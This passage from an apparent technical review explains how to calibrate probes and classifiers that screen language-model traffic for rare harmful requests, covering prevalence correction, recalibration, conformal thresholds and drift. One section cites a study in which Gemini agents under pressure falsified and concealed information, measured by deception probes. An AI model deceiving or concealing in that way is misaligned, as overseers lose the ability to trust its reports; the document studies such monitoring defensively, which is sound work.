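A developer who keeps the original class ratio avoids the shift by log r, but a small number of positives can bias the intercept in the other direction. King and Zeng warn that logistic regression makes rare events look too unlikely, even with thousands of observations. For a simple model with one predictor, R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* gives their approximation as

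bias of b ≈ (π_s − 0.5) / (n·π_s·(1−π_s)),

where n is the number of training examples. The bias arises because the log odds respond unevenly to chance. Suppose a sample should contain five positives on average. If it happens to contain four, the estimated log odds fall by 0.22, but if it contains six, they rise by only 0.18. Such errors average out to an estimate that is slightly too low.

With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the bias is −0.10, which makes the odds about 10% too low. This is small compared with a shift of 9.2 from balanced training, and smaller than the random error. In a model with only an intercept, the standard error of the log odds is √(1/5 + 1/1,750), or about 0.45, so the odds could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. The formula gives no bias for balanced data.

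Statisticians disagree about the best remedy. King and Zeng developed a correction for the bias, while Allison, in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, favours penalized likelihood, which also works when the classes are perfectly separable. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* cites results by Leitgöb in which King and Zeng's method somewhat overcorrected in samples below 200, while penalized likelihood seemed unbiased.

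The log odds are unbiased, but the predicted probabilities are not. In a model with only an intercept, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a positive and half a negative to the data. Five positives among 1,755 examples then count as 5.5 among 1,756, which makes the average predicted probability 10% too high. These methods do little for a probe with 8,192 weights and five positives, for which separation and the choice of penalty matter far more.

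### Probes that scored too low

The calibration curves of McKenzie and colleagues show an error that the class ratio does not explain. For each outside dataset, they plotted the scores of their three best kinds of probe against the stakes as rated by GPT-4o. On most of the curves, the probes underestimated the stakes.

The test sets were half high-stakes, as were the training messages before filtering. If both ratios were exactly one half, r would be 1 and correcting for it would have no effect.

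Filtering may have left the training data somewhat uneven. If only 40% of the remaining messages were high-stakes, r would be 0.67, and a message with an even chance of being high-stakes would score 0.4. But an uneven ratio would shift the log odds by the same amount on every test set, so it would not by itself explain why the size of the error differed between datasets. Calibration was especially poor on social media posts about mental health and on conversations between doctors and patients. The researchers suspect chance in the case of the conversations, since that test set had only 86 examples. The mental health posts are stronger evidence of another cause because the probes also ranked them relatively poorly, which suggests that the probes had not learned what makes such posts high-stakes.

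The most likely general explanation is that real messages differ from those GPT-4o wrote, even within the same class. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, so some of the gap could reflect its judgement of what counts as high-stakes. Most detectors that used a language model, either prompted or retrained for the task, were also poorly calibrated.

Scores that are too low on a balanced test set can still be too high in traffic. Suppose half of the messages that score 0.3 in a balanced test are high-stakes, so the odds implied by the score are 2.3 times too low. If only one message in 10,000 is high-stakes in traffic, balanced training makes the odds 9,999 times too high, and the two errors combined leave them about 4,300 times too high. Correcting only for the class ratio would make the odds 2.3 times too low again.

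## Correcting the probabilities

If the training data differ from traffic only in their class ratio, and a developer knows both ratios, they can correct the detector's log-odds scores by subtracting the log-odds of harm in the training data and adding the log-odds of harm in traffic. Usually the developer doesn't know how common harm is in traffic, and has to estimate it from unlabelled requests or label some. Estimates from unlabelled requests tend to fail when harm is as rare as one in 10,000. Labelling works better, provided the developer selects requests so that enough of them are harmful.

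### When the prevalence is known

Write logit(p) for log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. The correction is

corrected logit = logit(score) − logit(π_s) + logit(π).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula for probabilities, assuming that only the base rate changes. If a probe is trained on balanced data and used where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 corrects to a probability of about 0.0098. The score's logit is 4.595, and subtracting logit(0.5), which is 0, and adding logit(0.0001), which is −9.210, gives a corrected logit of −4.615. The raw score has to be about 0.9999 for the corrected probability to be one half.

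Developers who discarded negatives at random can use the share they kept, β, instead of the two prevalences. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied this case. Keeping a share β of the negatives multiplies the odds by 1/β, so the corrected probability is

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1),

where p_s is the raw score. Balancing data with one positive in 10,000 means keeping one negative in 9,999, and the formula again turns 0.99 into 0.0098.

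One easy mistake is to use the raw share of positives as π_s when the developer trained with class weights. π_s is then the weighted share, which is 0.5 with balanced weights even if the data contain five positives and 1,750 negatives. Another is to round the scores, because the ones that matter most are all close to 1. Raw scores between 0.99985 and 0.99995 all round to about 0.9999, but their corrected probabilities range from 40% to 67%, so it is safer to store the logit.

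A corrected probability can be weighed directly against the consequences of an error. If correct decisions have no cost, Elkan's rule is to flag a request when its probability of harm exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.91. An operator who applied the 0.1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag nearly all traffic.

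The result is accurate only if the figure for π is accurate. If the developer assumes one harmful request in 10,000 but the true rate is one in 1,000, all corrected odds are ten times too low, and the request that scored 0.99 gets a probability of 1% instead of 9%. The formula also can't correct saturated scores, or errors that vary from one kind of request to another.

### Importance weights

The developer can make the same correction during training by weighting each positive by π/π_s and each negative by (1−π)/(1−π_s), which gives the weighted data the same class ratio as traffic. For balanced data and a prevalence of one in 10,000, the weights are 0.0002 for positives and 1.9998 for negatives.

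For a logistic model of the right form, this should only move the constant b, which the developer could have done without retraining. If the form is only approximately right, this also shifts the most influence on the fit from requests with a true probability near one in 10,000 to those with a true probability near one half. That may suit an operator who acts only on the most suspicious requests.

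The importance weights also make the penalty on large entries of w much stronger relative to the data loss. Suppose there are 4,000 positives and 4,000 negatives. Without the weights, a probe that gives every example the same score has a total loss of at least 5,545, so learning to tell the classes apart can reduce the loss by at most that much. With the weights, the maximum reduction is 8.2. The same penalty setting is therefore almost 700 times as strong relative to the data loss, and would shrink w far more unless the developer retuned it.

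When weights differ within a class, a few examples can dominate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w here stands for an example's weight. In the earlier example, where mining found 800 of 1,000 positives of one kind and 50 of 1,000 of another, weights of 1.25 and 20 restore the true mix. But the 850 positives then have an effective sample size of only 188. Suppose traffic also held 1,000 requests of a third kind, of which mining found one. That example would need a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size would fall to 9. A kind that mining never finds has no example to weight.

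There is little reason to retrain a detector when only the class ratio differs between training and deployment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports experiments in which adjusting a calibrated classifier's outputs worked better than retraining it with estimated class weights.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A detector's flag rate depends on prevalence, so it is tempting to work backwards from one to the other. The flag rate is π·recall + (1−π)·false-positive rate. Solving for π gives

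π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the idea to any number of classes and proved that the estimate converges to the true prevalence as the data grow. The estimate converges even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, but prior shift must be the only change between training and use, the training data must include every class that occurs in use, and the classifier must distinguish the classes to some degree. With two classes, this means recall and the false-positive rate must differ.

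In the million-request example, the detector flags 1.0089% of traffic. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula returns the correct prevalence of 0.01%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.9% but the developer believes it is 1%, the detector flags 0.9089% of traffic and the estimated prevalence is −0.10%. If the false-positive rate is really 1.1%, the estimate is 0.12%, about twelve times the true prevalence. The formula is useless here because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate is ten times the prevalence.

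Some users of the formula replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when the flag rate is below the false-positive rate of 3.2%. For a safety detector, this would replace an obviously impossible estimate with a reassuring one. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested a language model as a judge of other agents' conversations, points out that no correction can recover the true prevalence if the detector flags nothing.

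The formula works well when positives are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many add-on skills for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. A classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%. The false-positive rate was measured on 137 harmless skills, so its standard error was about two percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable when the prevalence is 26%, but it would be 200 times a prevalence of 0.01%.

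Measuring the false-positive rate more precisely takes many labels. If the rate is 1%, people must check about 990,000 harmless requests to reduce the standard error to 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of that size would also contain about 99 harmful requests, and counting them would estimate the prevalence, π, to within about 10%. For the same number of labels, the flag-rate estimate is more accurate than counting only if the false-positive rate is below roughly π·recall². In the example, that threshold is 0.008%, and at that rate more than half of the detector's alarms would already be true.

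A developer can't avoid labelling data by assuming that unlabelled traffic is harmless. The measured false-positive rate would then equal the flag rate, so the estimated prevalence would be zero whatever the true prevalence.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), describes how Pinterest handles this. A language model labels a daily sample of content, and the researchers use the labels to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. They calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured positives false. They leave the result uncorrected unless the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the million-request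 example, the false-positive rate is 99% of the flag rate, so the correction would remove nearly all of the measured prevalence.

Applying the formula only to a group in which positives are more common can help. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for a condition present in about one in 1,000, and corrected the count only within a preselected group where the apparent prevalence was about 1,000 times higher. The corrected count does not include positives outside the group, so researchers still have to estimate how many the selection missed.

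The labels could serve for months, since the developer can reuse the measured recall and false-positive rate on new traffic. This works only if both rates stay the same, and an update to the language model can change them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts, fixed a threshold, and replaced the underlying model with a related one. The largest change came when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by less than 0.006. A developer who kept using the old rates, including the old recall of 39.6%, would estimate that 37% of requests were harmful in traffic that contained none.

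### Estimating prevalence from all the scores

A flag rate uses only one fact about each score, which side of the threshold it falls on. In 2002 Saerens and colleagues published a method that uses the scores themselves. It is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for alternating between estimates of unknown labels and estimates of a model's parameters. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps:

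1. Start with π_s as the estimate of the prevalence.
2. Correct the score of every unlabelled request as if this estimate were the true prevalence.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the detector in the million-request example gives only two scores, one for flagged requests and one for the rest. After balanced training, a flagged request has odds of 90 to 1 (a score of 0.989), and any other request has odds of about 0.1 to 1 (a score of 0.092). The estimates start at 50%, then fall to 10.1%, 2.0%, 0.86% and 0.53%. They eventually settle at 0.01%, the same answer the flag-rate formula gives.

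The EM estimate needs roughly 300 rounds to come within 10% of the true value, because the change in each round becomes tiny when positives are rare. A program that stopped once the estimate changed by less than one in a million would report 0.017%, which is about 70% too high. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that with two classes it is more efficient to solve directly for the value to which EM would converge. The paper also shows that, under prior shift, this value is the true prevalence if the class distributions are known exactly.

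With real scores, EM can do better than a single flag rate because it gives more weight to very high scores, where most requests may be harmful. But this makes it depend on those scores being well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that EM is guaranteed to find the true prevalence only if the classifier is fully calibrated on its training distribution. A probe with too few examples to calibrate its top scores doesn't meet this condition.

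With the two-score detector, EM misestimates the base rate if the scores assume the wrong false-positive rate. If they assume 1% and the true rate is 0.9%, the estimate moves towards zero, because it can't be negative, and so does every corrected probability. If the true rate is 1.1%, the estimate settles at 0.12%, the same value the flag-rate formula gives.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested EM on models that return probabilities for a list of options. They simulated changes in prevalence by resampling labelled test data. For a commercial model called Jev, they measured the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin. EM lowered this error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate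 speech, the two datasets on which Jev was initially worst calibrated. It had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled data lowered the error much further.

Jev had no training data for these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues replaced π_s with its average prediction on a separate set of examples. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, EM's estimates got worse as calibration worsened, but they stayed much closer to the true class frequencies than uncorrected estimates did. The shifts in the main test were moderate, so this is weak evidence about how well EM works at a prevalence of one in 10,000. If the true prevalence is 0.01%, an estimate of 0.1% is much closer than one of 50%, but it still gives odds ten times too high.

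When scores rise, unlabelled scores alone may not be enough to determine whether harm has become more common or harmless requests have started to score higher. The methods above assume that harmless requests have not started to score higher. Shire and Kim cite a related result, for probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every possible model update.

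### Recalibrating on labelled traffic

A developer who has labelled requests from traffic can fit a new function that maps the probe's scores to probabilities. The usual methods differ in how flexible this function is. Let s be the logit of the raw score.

| Method | Recalibrated probability | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | σ(s + c) | One shift, c |
| Temperature scaling | σ(s/T) | One positive scaling factor, T |
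| Platt scaling | σ(a·s + c) | A scaling factor, a, and a shift, c |
| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing step function of s | The height of every step |

Temperature scaling is popular for overconfident neural networks, but it can't undo a change in class ratio. A raw score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and dividing 0 by any temperature leaves 0. After balanced training, this score should be corrected to 0.0001. A score of 0.99 should be corrected to 0.0098, so its logit has to change from 4.6 to −4.6. Only a negative temperature could do that, and it would reverse the ranking of all requests. Adding a bias term solves the problem, and with two classes this is the same as Platt scaling on the logit.

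The intercept-only version is the simplest one that works. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses it for clinical predictions, and chooses c so that the average corrected probability equals the share of positives in a labelled pilot sample. The developer doesn't need to know π_s. If the class ratio is the only source of error, c will be about −9.2 in the running example. c will also correct for any other error that shifts all log odds by the same amount, such as scores that are uniformly too low.

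Platt scaling can also correct scores that are too extreme or too close together. Few positives and a poorly chosen penalty can cause either problem in probes. Shire and Kim needed changes in both the average and the spread of scores for harmless inputs to explain how model updates affected false alarms, which also supports correcting the scale.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, found that Platt scaling, which has two parameters, can fail on models trained with most negatives discarded. It may be appropriate if it would calibrate the same kind of model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend replacing the straight line a·s + c with a smooth curve in s, which performed well in their simulations and case study.

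Isotonic regression fits a step function to the scores, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. The height of each step is the observed share of harmful requests among the labelled requests in a range of scores. With few harmful examples, the probabilities at both ends are implausible. Every score below that of the lowest-scoring harmful request gets a probability of exactly zero, and if the highest-scoring labelled request is harmful, every score above it gets a probability of one. Requests on the same step also get the same probability, which loses some of the probe's ranking.

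### How many positives recalibration takes

The number of positives, rather than the total number of labels, limits how accurate these methods can be. With k positives and many more negatives, the standard error of c in the intercept-only method is about 1/√k, as long as harm is unlikely at most scores. With 20 positives, the standard error is 0.22, so the odds will typically be off by about 25%.

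Platt scaling has to estimate the slope from the same positives. Its standard error at a given score is about

√((1 + d²)/k),

where d is the distance from the average positive, in standard deviations of the positives' logits. At the average the accuracy is the same as with the intercept alone. Two standard deviations away, it takes 100 positives to match what the intercept-only method achieves with 20. For isotonic regression, five steps with 20 positives each would also take 100, but positives are rarely spread so evenly, so it will often need several hundred. Temperature scaling estimates a single number and could manage with fewer than Platt scaling, but no number of positives would let it fix the intercept.

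These are rough calculations, and published results that use far fewer labels mostly concern common events. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates from outside whether a language model's answers are reliable, used 100 labelled examples to reduce its calibration error from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression. But a random sample of 100 requests from the million-request service has a 99% chance of containing no positives.

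Researchers have tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression on activation probes too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct from incorrect medical statements, in 16 combinations of language model and writing style. Platt scaling cut the average calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. Even with Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, the usual limit for calling a classifier well calibrated.

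*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used probes on hidden states to measure confidence. Platt scaling improved the Brier score of a linear probe from 0.198 to 0.184 and of a small neural network from 0.202 to 0.196. A well-calibrated classifier can't have a Brier score that high if either outcome is rare, so recalibration was much easier here than it would be for rare harms.

No published study seems to apply the class-ratio correction, EM or the flag-rate estimate to a safety probe at a realistic prevalence of harm, so the case for or against them rests on the mathematics and on results from other classifiers.

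A single recalibration may also be wrong for parts of the traffic. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) trained probes on English problems to predict whether a model would succeed. The probes still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Spreading the same number of labels over several languages made the scores more comparable across them. With only 20 positives in total, a developer would struggle to fit a separate correction for each language.

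Calibration error is a poor guide when harm is rare, because it weights each bin by its share of all predictions. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests get a corrected probability of 0.5, but only 5% of those 1,000 are harmful. An operator relying on that probability would overestimate the risk tenfold, yet these requests add just 0.00045 to the calibration error. Comparing predicted and observed harm among the high-scoring requests alone is more informative.

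### Labelling an enriched sample

At a prevalence of one in 10,000, finding 20 positives by random sampling takes about 200,000 labels. In the million-request example, 90 of the 10,089 flagged requests are harmful, so labelling about 2,200 flagged requests would be enough to find 20. The developer also needs to label some unflagged requests, because a sample of only flagged requests can't be used to estimate how often unflagged ones are harmful.

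Dobi and colleagues do this with a probability of selection that rises with an item's risk score and its number of views. A small constant in the formula gives even the least suspicious items some chance of selection. They then weight each labelled item by the inverse of its selection probability. A developer can recalibrate a probe in the same way:

1. Choose a selection probability for every request, and record it.
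2. Draw the sample and have people label it.
3. Fit the intercept or the Platt parameters, multiplying each request's loss by 1/(its selection probability).
4. Calculate the effective sample size of the positives.

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests from the million. Each flagged request has a weight of about 10, and about nine of them are positive. Each unflagged request has a weight of 990, and there is a 1% chance that one of them is positive. If one is, it counts as much as 98 flagged requests. The ten positives then have an effective sample size of 1.2, and the estimated prevalence is almost eleven times too high. Sampling less heavily by risk reduces this danger but finds fewer positives. Dobi and colleagues recommend testing the settings for a few days and enriching the sample no more than is needed to find enough positives.

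If selection depends only on the probe's score, the weights aren't always necessary. Among requests with the same score, the share that are harmful is then the same in the sample as in traffic, apart from chance variation. An unweighted fit is therefore valid if the recalibration curve has the right shape, and it avoids the instability that very large weights cause. But the raw share of harmful requests in the sample is still not an estimate of π.

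Weights are essential if something other than the probe's score influenced the selection, such as a second classifier or user reports. Suppose 1% of the requests with a certain probe score are harmful, and a text classifier flags 80% of these but only 5% of the harmless ones. About 14% of the flagged requests are then harmful, so recalibrating on them alone without weights would give that score a 14% probability of harm instead of 1%.

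### What each method assumes

| Method | What the developer needs | What it assumes | How it fails when harm is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by the class ratio | π and π_s | Each class has the same examples in training and traffic, and scores are accurate at π_s | An error in π multiplies all odds |
| Importance weights | Class ratios or selection probabilities | Every kind of example could enter the data | A few heavy examples dominate |
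| Flag-rate estimate | Flag rate, recall and false-positive rate | Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in traffic | The error in the false-positive rate exceeds π |
| EM | Unlabelled scores and π_s | Each class has the same examples, and scores are calibrated at π_s | The estimate goes to zero or far too high |
| Intercept only | Labelled traffic with about 20 positives | All log odds are off by the same amount | Too few positives to fix the shift |
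| Platt scaling | Labelled traffic with about 100 positives | True log odds are a straight-line function of the probe's | Large errors far from the average positive |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled traffic | Log odds are off only by a positive factor | It can't correct the class ratio |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled traffic, often with several hundred positives | Higher scores never mean less harm | Probabilities of exactly zero or one |

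## Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

An operator who only wants to flag the most suspicious requests can leave the probe's scores uncorrected. The operator runs the probe on a large sample of harmless traffic, decides what share of it the probe may flag, and sets the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of harmful traffic and no estimate of its prevalence.

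### Choosing the quantile

Suppose the operator has scored n harmless cases and wants a false-positive rate of at most α. The obvious choice is the score that a share α of the sample exceeds, but in a finite sample this threshold is slightly too low on average. A better rule is to sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the kth one, where

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the sample is too small for the target, and the only safe choice is to flag nothing.

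The rule works because, if the next harmless case comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the combined ranking. The probe flags the case only if its score takes one of the top n+1−k places, which happens with probability (n+1−k)/(n+1). The choice of k keeps this probability at or below α for any distribution of scores. The rule is a simple form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a sample of past scores into a guarantee about the next one.

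For a target of 0.05%, 1,998 harmless cases are too few, because k would be 1,999, one more than the number of cases. With 1,999 cases, k is also 1,999, so the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and a single odd request can determine it. The guarantee holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. In about 14% of samples of 1,999 cases, the true false-positive rate would be more than twice the target. With 39,999 cases, the threshold is the 20th-highest score, and the true rate will typically differ from the target by about a fifth of the target.

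The sample also has to be separate from the training data. A linear probe with thousands of weights can give every training negative a low score, so a threshold set on those negatives would be too low for new traffic. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, split their harmless data into three parts for a similar detector, which uses inconsistencies between an image classifier's layers to detect images altered to fool the classifier. They fitted the detector on the first part, used the second to put its two component scores on a common scale, and set the threshold on the third. With 5,000 images for the threshold and a target of flagging 5%, the detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 harmless images, a gap that chance could easily produce.

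### What counts as one case

The guarantee applies to whatever the operator counts as one case. As with an agent's steps and tasks, a threshold that only 0.05% of tokens exceed could flag far more than 0.05% of conversations. To avoid this, the operator can take the highest score in each harmless conversation and apply the rule to those scores. The sample then needs at least 1,999 conversations, however many tokens each one contains.

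When training their probe for Claude, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged its log odds over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single token with a misleading activation could not trigger a refusal. They also weighted the highest-scoring tokens most heavily in the training loss. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange therefore adds a lot to the loss, while low scores at the harmless start of an exchange that later becomes harmful add little.

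A constant threshold doesn't suit scores that rise as a task goes on. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector reads the model's final-layer activations and computes a failure score at each step. In one version, the score sums contributions from all steps so far, so it rises during successful runs too. A constant threshold low enough to catch early failures would also flag many long successful runs.

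The detector therefore uses a threshold that changes over time,

δ_t = μ_t + h_t,

where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at step t and h_t is a margin. In the simplest case, the margin is the same at every step. For each successful run in a calibration sample, the developer finds the largest amount by which its score exceeds μ_t at any step, and then applies the quantile rule to these amounts. A new successful run has a probability of at least 1−α of staying below the resulting threshold from start to finish.

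This guarantee doesn't strictly cover new tasks, where the detector is also meant to catch failures, because the calibration runs come from the same tasks as the training runs. The two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.81 and 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this method and focuses on changes in conditions after deployment. Robot failures are also much more common than harmful requests. Models of this kind typically succeed at only 30% to 60% of unfamiliar tasks, so most alarms can be correct even at a fairly high false-positive rate.

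### How much recall is left

Setting the threshold on harmless cases limits false alarms, but the operator still needs harmful examples to measure the probe's recall at that threshold. A small change in the target false-alarm rate can change recall substantially.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested deception probes on runs in which Gemini agents used software tools under pressure. It replayed the runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, trained the probes on that model's activations, and set the threshold on neutral turns, which contained no deception. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

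A stricter threshold can lower precision, although operators often assume the opposite. At any given prevalence, precision depends on recall divided by the false-positive rate. In this case, that ratio fell from 28 to 19 when the target rate went from 2% to 1%, so the stricter threshold would have lower precision as well as lower recall. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted false alarms per turn and detections per run. But it suggests that many neutral turns were among the highest-scoring, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

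### When harmless traffic changes

The quantile rule assumes that future harmless cases resemble the sample. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when this assumption fails. It studied phishing detectors for organisations that set their thresholds on public email collections because privacy rules, for instance, make it hard to collect their own legitimate emails. The detectors were text classifiers, but the quantile rule works the same way for probes.

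The researchers trained logistic classifiers on known phishing emails and an older collection of legitimate ones. They set the threshold to flag 1% of those legitimate emails, then ran the classifiers on emails from 2025. The table gives the share of legitimate 2025 emails that each classifier flagged, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Legitimate emails used for the threshold | Classifier on word frequencies | Classifier on text embeddings | CyberCane |
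|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS, broad email traffic from 2008 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| SpamAssassin, from 2002 | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| Ling-Spam, a single academic mailing list | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

The trained classifiers had false-positive rates 9 to 94 times the 1% target. For a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, a 20% false-positive rate means about 2,000 false alarms daily, instead of 100 at the target rate. Even when the researchers set the threshold above the score of every legitimate SpamAssassin email in their calibration sample, the better classifier still flagged 8.9% of the new ones.

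The classifiers still ranked phishing emails above legitimate ones. One trained detector, which compares an email with its nearest phishing and legitimate neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.989 on the new emails but a false-positive rate of 22.5% at the SpamAssassin threshold. Changes in the phishing emails did not cause the extra false positives either. When the legitimate emails came from the same source and only the phishing emails changed, from human-written to machine-written, no detector's false-positive rate went far above its target.

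Such a change multiplies the false-positive rate more when the target is strict. Suppose the log odds of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and a change in traffic raises all of them by one standard deviation. A false-positive rate of 20% then rises to 56%, which is less than three times the target. A rate of 1% rises to 9.2%, and a rate of 0.05% rises to 1.1%, which is 22 times the target. The phishing results follow the same pattern. At a 1% target, the better of the two trained classifiers had a false-positive rate 9 to 72 times the target. At the strictest targets that the calibration samples allowed, between 0.28% and 0.43%, the rate was 15 to 151 times the target.

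A broad calibration sample reduced false alarms. In a further test, Hakim and colleagues kept the phishing emails fixed, set the threshold on one older collection and applied it to another, trying all six combinations. The better trained classifier flagged between 7.6% and 58.4% of legitimate emails in four combinations, but at most 0.3% in the two where the threshold came from the broad CEAS sample. Thresholds set on the 2025 emails and applied to the older collections also kept every detector below the target on average. In these cases the thresholds were too strict, which lowers recall instead of causing false alarms.

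CyberCane, a detector built by Hakim and colleagues, scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing emails. Legitimate emails affect only its threshold, whereas they also affect the scores of the trained classifiers. This design lowered the false-positive rate by a factor of 2.7 to 6.1, but also lowered recall. With the SpamAssassin threshold, CyberCane caught 86.4% of phishing emails, compared with 98.2% and 99.7% for the trained classifiers. A similar detector could compare a request's activations with those of known harmful requests, but they did not test activations.

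Probes can have the same problem when prompts become longer. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts. One probe scored every token in 20 different ways and added up the highest score from each. It flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts, but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a longer prompt, each of the 20 highest scores is more likely to be large by chance, so the false-positive rate would have risen even if the mix of topics had stayed the same. Updating the language model can also invalidate a threshold. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% after an update.

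When a change in harmless traffic causes too many false positives, the remedy is to reset the threshold on the new traffic. Yun and colleagues found that their detector flagged too many images when the harmless ones changed severely. Resetting the threshold on harmless images of the new kind brought the false-positive rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five cases they tried, near the 5% target. Hakim and colleagues also report that trained classifiers stay near their target false-positive rate when an organisation calibrates them on its own emails.

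A company that runs a language model usually has recent traffic to calibrate on, and almost all of it is harmless. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a sample of 40,000 requests contains about four harmful ones. For a target false positive rate of 0.05%, the threshold lies near the 20th-highest score, so people need to check only the top 50 or so requests, remove any harmful ones, and set the threshold using the rest of the sample. Harmful requests further down the ranking have almost no effect on the threshold.

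Without this check, the target would limit the overall flag rate, which includes true alarms. The difference is small until harm becomes more common. Suppose a wave of attacks raises the share of harmful requests to 0.1%, and the operator keeps resetting the threshold so that the probe flags 0.05% of traffic. The probe would then miss at least half of the harmful requests, however well it ranks them. The same limit applies if the operator sets the flag rate by how many cases reviewers can handle.

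### Thresholds and refusals at Anthropic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the real-world refusal rates of several systems that screen Claude conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with a target of 0.1%.

The first system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and refused 0.073% of production traffic. The second used a single classifier that read the whole exchange, and refused 0.038%. The third ran a smaller classifier before an updated version of the second system's classifier, and refused 0.036%. Only the larger classifier in the third system had the 0.1% target, and the system refused an exchange only if its scores exceeded both classifiers' thresholds, which partly explains the lower rate.

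All three systems refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, so they probably gave harmless conversations lower scores in production than on WildChat. An error in this direction benefits users but probably reduces recall somewhat. If the researchers had applied the same target to production traffic, they could have used lower thresholds, which would have caught at least as many attacks.

The final system starts with an activation probe. The researchers tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The first published version of these classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38%.

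Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter public summary, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The research paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flags, so it includes any true alarms. From the definition of the flag rate,

false-positive rate ≤ flag rate / (1−π),

which is almost exactly 0.05% when harm is rare. In the million-request example, a flag rate of 0.05% means 500 alarms. If 90 of them are true, the false-positive rate is 0.041% and precision is 18%. If none are true, the false-positive rate is 0.05% and precision is zero. The flag rate therefore gives a good estimate of how many harmless requests the system refuses, but almost no information about precision.

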